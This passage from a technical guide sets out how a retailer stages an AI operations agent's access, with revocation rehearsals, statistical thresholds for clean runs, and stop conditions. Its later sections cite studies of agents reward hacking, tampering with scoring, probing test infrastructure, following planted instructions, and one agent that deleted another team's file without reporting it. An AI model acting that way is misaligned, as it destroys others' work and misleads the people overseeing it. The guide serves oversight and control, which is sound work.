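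Azure's agent can't delete resources, so when a team switches it off, a person also has to remove anything it created. The company can therefore undo some actions that the agent can't undo itself.

The team should also rehearse withdrawing the agent's access. On AWS, removing the agent from a role's trust policy stops the agent from getting new credentials for that role, but credentials it already has can work until they expire unless an administrator also revokes the role's active sessions. The team should then check the account's log to confirm that the agent's next request failed. It should also restore at least one recent backup without the supplier's help, which PocketOS could not do.

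### Which service goes next

The first service should have enough incidents for the team to learn from, but its failures should do little harm. Its engineers should also want the agent, because they will have to compare the agent's diagnoses with their own.

The agent can move from one service to the same team's other services, and then to teams with similar systems and data. Evidence from one service applies to another only as far as the two are similar. The agent should start with read-only access to each new service in production, though it may need less time at that stage than it did with the first.

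A company that creates its Agent Spaces from a standard template can still enable them for a few teams at a time, and it should roll out later template changes in the same order.

### Shop goes through the stages

The retailer starts with the Shop non-production agent, which reads the 8 important resources in development and staging. In the second week, the agent includes a real customer's name in a report because a developer had restored a production backup into staging to investigate a bug. The team removes the data and restarts this stage of the rollout.

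Next, the agent may propose changes to those 8 resources. AWS's agent waits for approval in every environment, so Shop's developers approve each change. Because little is at stake, they can also break things on purpose. In one exercise, the agent repairs a lost connection by adding a route. The agent won't delete the route, so the engineers write instructions for undoing the repair and practise it themselves.

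For production, the retailer sets up a separate Shop production agent. The agent first covers only the catalogue, which uses 3 of Shop's 12 production resources. It diagnoses live incidents, and engineers repair them without its help. It fails to diagnose one incident because the cause was a route change in the network account, so the retailer gives it read access to that account. The retailer later adds access to the pipeline because of a failed release. Once the agent also covers Shop's other services, it can read all 17 resources in the segment's design.

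The retailer then allows approved changes, but only to the catalogue, so the action role covers a quarter of Shop production's exposure. The on-call engineers get a fake request about once a month. When two engineers approve one that names the checkout database, the retailer keeps the agent at this stage and rewrites the request so the resource's name comes first.

Letting the agent act alone is harder to justify. AWS's own change operations always need approval, so the retailer would have to build a tool that can only restart the catalogue or add a server. That would go against AWS's advice to connect only read-only tools. If the agent proposes ten restarts a month and each waits six minutes for an engineer, the tool would save an hour a month. The catalogue keeps working slowly during the wait, so the retailer decides that the time saved doesn't justify the tool and keeps Shop at the approval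 stage.

Payments production comes next, starting with read access after the team has checked its logs for card data. The EU segment follows once the retailer has settled the legal questions about its findings. Platform is the last to get permission to make changes, because a mistake in the pipeline could reach every account.

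## Deciding with numbers when to widen or narrow an agent's access

Shop's team moved its agent through the stages largely on judgement. If every segment did the same, one team might promote an agent after ten good repairs and another after a thousand. The retailer therefore needs common measures, with limits it sets before each trial.

### What to count

| Measure | How to count it | Where the figures come from |
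|---|---|---|
| Correct root causes | Incidents where the agent names the cause that engineers later confirm | Engineers' repair records |
| Harmful or out-of-scope actions | Changes, reports and proposals that did harm or would have done | Account logs and reviewed samples |
| Attempts to cross a boundary | Requests to accounts, data or networks outside the segment, successful or not | Refusals in the target's logs, decoy credentials |
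| Approvals refused | Requests that an engineer turned down, with the reason | Approval records |
| Causes missed for lack of access | Incidents whose confirmed cause lay in an account the agent couldn't read | Engineers' repair records |
| Time to undo | Time from the decision to reverse a change until someone has checked the restored state | Rehearsals and real reversals |

The count of root causes should include every incident the agent received. Otherwise, an agent that answers only the easy ones will look accurate.

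If an agent proposes a dangerous action, the proposal counts as harmful even if an engineer refuses it. Taneja and Weber (2026) point out in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* that a record of approved actions partly reflects the reviewer's judgment, because the reviewer removed the bad ones. Before a company lets an agent act alone, it needs to know how often the agent would fail without that reviewer.

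Harm also varies in severity. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users of AI agents reported publicly. It rates 78.8% of them as negligible or minor, 17.1% as significant because recovery took real effort, and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical. People choose what to post, so these shares don't describe ordinary work. A company can still use the same scale, and should count severe harm separately so that many trivial faults don't hide it.

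The number of refused approvals is the hardest measure to interpret. It may fall because the agent has improved or because the engineers have stopped reading the requests, so the retailer should compare it with the share of fake requests the engineers catch.

### Why usefulness and harm need separate limits

Suppose a company gives an agent one point for each correct diagnosis and subtracts one for each harmful action. Over 100 incidents, an agent with 90 correct diagnoses and 10 harmful actions scores 80. An agent with 80 correct diagnoses and no harmful actions also scores 80, but most companies would much rather give the second agent access to their production systems.

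The two problems also need opposite remedies. An agent that misses causes may need to read more accounts, while one that does harm should lose access, so a single score doesn't show which change to make.

The team should write down both limits before the trial starts, because an owner who has waited three months for an agent will be tempted to call 68% close enough to 70%. Jarmak recommends choosing the smallest difference that would change the decision, so that the team can't redefine success after seeing the results.

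In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) turn this into a procedure. A company defines success and a reliability target, then uses one set of cases to decide which of the agent's answers people should review. Without changing that decision, it then tests it on new cases. They tried the procedure with 16 agent systems on 750 medical audit cases. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. But to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. A company therefore can't judge from an agent's accuracy how much of its engineers' time the agent will need, because that depends on how easily the engineers can pick out the agent's mistakes.

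### How many clean runs are enough

A run here is one complete investigation or one proposed change, and a clean run is one without a harmful action. If an agent fails in a share `p` of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of `n` clean runs in a row is `(1 − p)^n`. A long clean record would be unlikely if `p` were high. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of `p` that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

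```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 300 clean runs, the company can say the failure rate is below 1%. It needs about 3,000 clean runs to say the rate is below 0.1%.

A failure raises the requirement. With one failure in `n` runs, the company has to add the chance of exactly one failure to the chance of none:

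```
(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05
```

These are the smallest numbers of runs that support each limit at 95% confidence:

| Failures seen | Below 5% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 6,294 |

A company can do fewer runs if it accepts less confidence. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control programs trained by trial and error, uses the same method at 90% confidence and needs 45, 77 and 105 runs for the 5% limit. At that confidence level, an agent that fails exactly 5% of the time has about a 10% chance of passing instead of 5%.

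Many teams use far fewer runs than this. Taneja and Weber calculate that ten clean approvals, a common rule, can't rule out a failure rate of 25.9%. Ten runs are therefore too few to tell a flawless agent from one that fails a quarter of the time. The 25.9% is not the chance that the next action will fail.

A strict rule also holds back good agents. An agent that fails once in a thousand runs has only a 74% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. If the retailer plans from the start for 473 runs and allows one failure, the same agent has a 92% chance of passing, and the evidence still supports a failure rate below 1%. This is a sensible trade when failures are minor, but the retailer should allow none when they are severe.

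### How the limit depends on the blast radius

Even with a failure rate just below 1%, an agent that takes 2,000 actions a month could fail about 20 times. Taneja and Weber give a similar warning about a 0.5% limit. Over 1,000 unattended actions, an agent at that limit would fail five times on average and have a 99.3% chance of failing at least once.

A company should therefore start from the number of failures it can tolerate each month, `F`. If the agent takes `A` actions a month, the highest acceptable failure rate is `F/A`, and the company needs about `3A/F` clean runs to show that the agent meets it. Collecting those runs takes about `3/F` months, however busy the agent is, because `A` cancels out.

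The retailer can set `F` from the exposure weights it gave its resources. Suppose it accepts 20 units of damage a month (another invented figure).

| What one failure could damage | Units | Failures tolerated a month | Clean service needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One test resource | 1 | 20 | 4 to 5 days |
| One production resource | 100 | 0.2 | 15 months |
| The catalogue's 3 production resources | 300 | 0.07 | 45 months |
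| All 12 resources in Shop production | 1,200 | 0.02 | 15 years |

The table's figures are conservative because they are based on every failure doing the most damage it can, but comparing the rows is still useful. An agent whose credentials cover one production resource at a time needs a twelfth as much evidence as it would with credentials for the whole segment. Reducing the blast radius is therefore usually a faster way to justify more autonomy than waiting for a longer record.

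Approval also shortens the wait. If engineers catch 80% of harmful requests, the agent can make five times as many requests for the same damage, so the wait falls from 15 months to three. If they catch only 13.6%, as paid testers did in Anthropic's experiment, the wait falls to 13 months. The retailer should use the catch rate from its own fake requests, but a small number of them gives only a rough figure.

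### How many correct diagnoses are enough

Suppose the retailer wants its agent to find at least 70% of causes, and in a trial the agent finds 30 out of 40, or 75%. The 95% interval, the range of true rates that fit this result reasonably well, runs from about 60% to 86%. Because that range includes rates below 70%, the trial doesn't establish that the agent meets the target.

The agent would have to find at least 34 of the 40 causes for the whole interval to lie above 70%. If it kept finding 75% of causes, the retailer would need about 320 incidents to get the whole interval above 70%.

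An agent that is only slightly better than the target will usually fail the 34-of-40 rule. An agent with a true accuracy of 75% would pass about one trial in ten, while one with 90% would pass nine in ten. Forty incidents are therefore enough to recognise a very good agent but not to distinguish a fair one from a poor one. A retailer that would accept 75% should choose either a longer trial or a lower target before the results arrive.

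Small changes in accuracy deserve little weight too. Jarmak cites 60,000 runs of a coding benchmark in which the score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. In Jarmak's own test of two set-ups, one led by 0.054 on a task family after a single run each, but by only 0.0035 after three runs each. If the retailer's agent drops from 78% to 75% one month, the difference may just be random variation.

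Accuracy can also be low because the agent couldn't see the cause. The count of causes missed for lack of access shows how often this happens. Shop's agent got read access to the network account after only one missed cause, because that account holds no customer data. For an account full of customer records, the retailer asks for at least three missed causes in 40 incidents, none of which a handover to the other segment solved quickly enough.

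### What breaks these sums

The formulas assume that each run is an independent test, but many runs resemble one another. Suppose the retailer tests 30 faults ten times each and all 300 runs are clean. If the agent always responds to the same fault in the same way, those runs amount to only 30 tests, and the failure rate could be as high as 9.5%. Repeats are useful for measuring how consistent the agent is, but for the harm limit the retailer should count different faults, preferably from different weeks and services.

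Agents that share information are even less independent. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study how reward hacking spreads among them. Reward hacking is cheating by passing an automated check without properly doing the task. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Rejecting the cheat gave little protection, as 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat.

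Agents in one Agent Space share memories, so a bad shortcut from one investigation may turn up in the next twenty. After a failure, the retailer should delete any memory or example that contains the shortcut before starting a new count. Runs that read the same bad memory count as one failure, but they also show how far a single mistake can spread.

Checking the data repeatedly causes a less obvious problem. Suppose a team restarts its count after each failure and promotes the agent as soon as it has 299 clean runs in a row. An agent that fails exactly 1% of the time will get there after about 1,900 runs on average, according to a formula that Taneja and Weber use to estimate the cost of approvals. At 2,000 actions a month, the team would probably promote the agent within a few weeks, even though it had not improved.

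The retailer should therefore decide in advance how long a trial will last and how many failures it will allow. If the agent fails, the team has to find the cause and change something before running another trial. The team should also record failed trials, because a pass on the fifth attempt is less convincing than a pass on the first.

The same problem arises when a company compares several approval rules on one set of pilot data and keeps the best, since one of them may look good by luck. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) tests all the candidate rules together and caps the overall chance of choosing one that exceeds the error limit. A simpler remedy is to choose the rule on half the data and test it on the other half, as Chatrath and colleagues do.

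Running many trials at once raises the risk that an agent will pass by luck. If the retailer tests all six of its agents and each one is exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one will pass is 26%. For 100 separate permissions, Taneja and Weber put the chance at 99.4%.

Some failures also go unnoticed. UK AISI, the British government's AI safety testing body, uses an automated monitor to look for cheating in its evaluations and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, says its own transcript review may also miss cases, although people checked every case of successful cheating it reports.

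If reviewers notice only half of all failures, 300 apparently clean runs support a failure rate below 2% rather than below 1%, and the retailer needs about 600 to support a rate below 1%. It can estimate the share of failures that reviewers notice by planting known errors in the agent's reports and counting how many they find. The estimate will be too high if planted errors are easier to spot than real ones.

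### When a change restarts the count

An agent's clean record applies only to the combination of model, instructions and tools that produced it. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026, shows how much the model alone can matter. One of its tests runs 20 models through 25 scenarios and measures how often each one cheats to complete a task, including by tampering with the scoring or crossing boundaries. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

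The rates below come from Gray Swan, Faisal and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
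| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. For Claude Opus 5.5, the interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, according to Faisal. But the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be due to chance. The rates apply to Gray Swan's scenarios, so the retailer shouldn't expect the same figures for its own incidents.

Staying with one developer doesn't solve the problem, since Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. A newer version of the same product can also behave differently. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, but the next update could cheat more often. If the retailer replaces its agent's model, 299 clean runs with the old one don't support any limit for the new one.

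A new prompt can matter nearly as much. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and had all 1,518 runs audited. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, but four models cheated more. Some of the cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's own infrastructure. Adding a stern warning to an agent's instructions may therefore make its behaviour worse, so a team has to test that change like any other.

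New tools and permissions need their own count. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one kind of action at a time, without carrying evidence over from one kind to another. The retailer can learn very little about how the agent edits firewall rules from a hundred good restarts.

While the count restarts, the retailer can keep the old version in production and have the new one investigate the same incidents with read-only access. Comparing the two incident by incident will take less time than two separate trials to determine whether the new version is more accurate. Establishing the limit on harmful changes takes longer, because the new version has to propose changes of its own.

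Some suppliers update the model behind a product without asking customers. Jarmak advises keeping the model version fixed, or recording that the supplier doesn't allow this. The retailer can also run the same 20 staged faults every week and treat a sudden change in the results as a sign that the model may have changed. This would catch only large differences.

### When to take access away

Widening an agent's access requires a long record, but one serious event is enough reason to narrow it. The event doesn't prove that the agent's failure rate is above the limit, since an agent that fails in only 0.5% of runs has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 300 runs. The retailer will therefore sometimes pull back an agent that was good enough, which makes some extra work for its engineers, but leaving a bad agent in production could do far more harm.

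Some events should stop the agent at once:

- It changes something without a required approval.
- It uses a credential that nobody gave it, including a decoy.
- It gets into an account or network outside its segment.
- It shows customer data to someone who shouldn't see it.
- It follows instructions that someone planted in a log or ticket.

Any engineer on call should be able to stop the agent without asking its owner, and alarms should stop it automatically where possible. The agent stays off until the team knows how the event happened. If a boundary failed, the team also has to repeat the isolation tests before switching the agent back on.

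Less urgent problems move the agent back one stage. These include an approved change that causes an outage, a boundary-crossing attempt that the account refused, or a change that takes longer than the limit to undo. The agent also moves back if its engineers approve two fake requests in a quarter, because the approval that made its access acceptable isn't working, even though the agent has done nothing wrong.

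If the agent becomes less accurate, finding fewer causes than before, but does no harm, the team should first check for missing data, a new model or an unfamiliar kind of incident. Taking away the agent's access to logs will make it even less accurate.

The retailer should also remove access that nobody needs, even if the agent has behaved perfectly. Companies often remove permissions after 90 days without use, but that can be too soon for an incident agent. Suppose the cause lies in the pipeline account in one incident out of 50, and Shop has 40 incidents a quarter. The agent would have a 45% chance of going a whole quarter without needing the account. Counting incidents is better than counting days. After 149 incidents in which no part of the cause was in the account, the retailer can say that fewer than 2% of incidents need it, using the same formula as for clean runs.

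The count should include only the times the agent needed the access. An agent may look at the pipeline in every investigation out of habit, so the access log will show constant use even if the agent rarely needs to look. A team can remove permission to make changes sooner than permission to read, because an engineer can make a rare change by hand.

### Where published guidance gives no numbers

AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)* gives the most detailed advice on releasing new versions of an agent. It recommends setting explicit thresholds for task accuracy, hallucinations and tool choice, and blocking any release that fails to meet them. It doesn't give values for these thresholds, so companies should base them on the agent's current performance and tighten them as its record grows.

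A gate based on an agent's current performance can catch a new version that is worse than the last one, but it works badly for deciding how much access the agent should have, because the agent's own record sets the standard. If 5% of its changes do harm today, the gate will accept a 5% rate of harm.

| Guidance | Condition for more access or autonomy | Number given |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, on new versions | Quality stays within explicit thresholds | None |
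| AWS, on Agent Spaces | Investigations lack an account or data | None |
| Microsoft, on Azure SRE Agent | Engineers consistently approve a pattern | Two to four weeks |
| Taneja and Weber | Clean approvals in a row for one kind of action | 29 to 149, depending on the risk |
| Chatrath and colleagues | New cases support the target | The company chooses |

Microsoft's figure is a length of time, so it could cover a few approvals or thousands. Taneja and Weber derive their numbers, but they acknowledge that their own software still ships with a threshold of ten for every kind of action it can promote. They argue that a clean record doesn't make an irreversible action reversible, so the software never promotes 13 of its 33 kinds of action, including deployments, destructive commands and access to credentials.

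AWS is more specific about rollback. It recommends that alarms automatically restore the agent's previous version within minutes when quality breaks a threshold, and that teams test this by deliberately triggering a rollback. But restoring the previous version doesn't undo the agent's changes to other systems. If a new version deletes a route at 14:05 and the alarm restores the old version at 14:10, the route is still missing. A company needs a separate time limit for undoing the agent's changes, and AWS's guidance on releases doesn't give one.

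### The retailer's criteria

The retailer writes the following table before its next trial. The targets are invented, but each number of runs follows from the formulas above.

| Stage the agent is leaving | Usefulness | Harm | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read in non-production | 34 of 40 staged faults diagnosed | No disclosure or boundary attempt in 59 investigations (below 5%) | All isolation tests passed |
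| Act in non-production | 34 of 40 repairs fix the fault | At most 1 harmful change in 93, none severe (below 5%) | Someone outside the team has undone each kind of change within 10 minutes |
| Read in production | 34 of 40 live incidents diagnosed, with evidence | No disclosure or boundary attempt in 299 investigations (below 1%) | Engineers can undo each planned change within 10 minutes |
| Act in production with approval | Enough time saved to justify the risk | No harmful proposal in 358 of the same kind | Engineers catch at least 9 of 10 fake requests |

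The limits for test systems are loose because a failure there does little harm and good behaviour in staging is weak evidence about production. If Shop has 200 incidents a year, collecting the 299 investigations in production would take 18 months. The retailer therefore also counts investigations of alarms that turn out to be harmless, since the agent can disclose a customer's name in those just as easily. With three such alarms for every real incident, it reaches 299 in about four and a half months.

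The figure of 358 comes from deciding to accept one harmful unattended change to the catalogue a year. At ten restarts a month, that is one in 120 restarts, and building the clean record would take three years. The retailer had already decided that saving an hour a month didn't justify letting Shop's agent act alone, and the three-year wait gives it no reason to reconsider.

Payments has the same usefulness targets but a tighter limit on disclosure, because its logs are more sensitive. Its agent needs 598 clean investigations to support a disclosure rate below 0.5%. For Platform, the retailer sets no numerical threshold for allowing unattended changes. One bad change to the pipeline could reach all 28 production resources, so a person will always have to approve each change.
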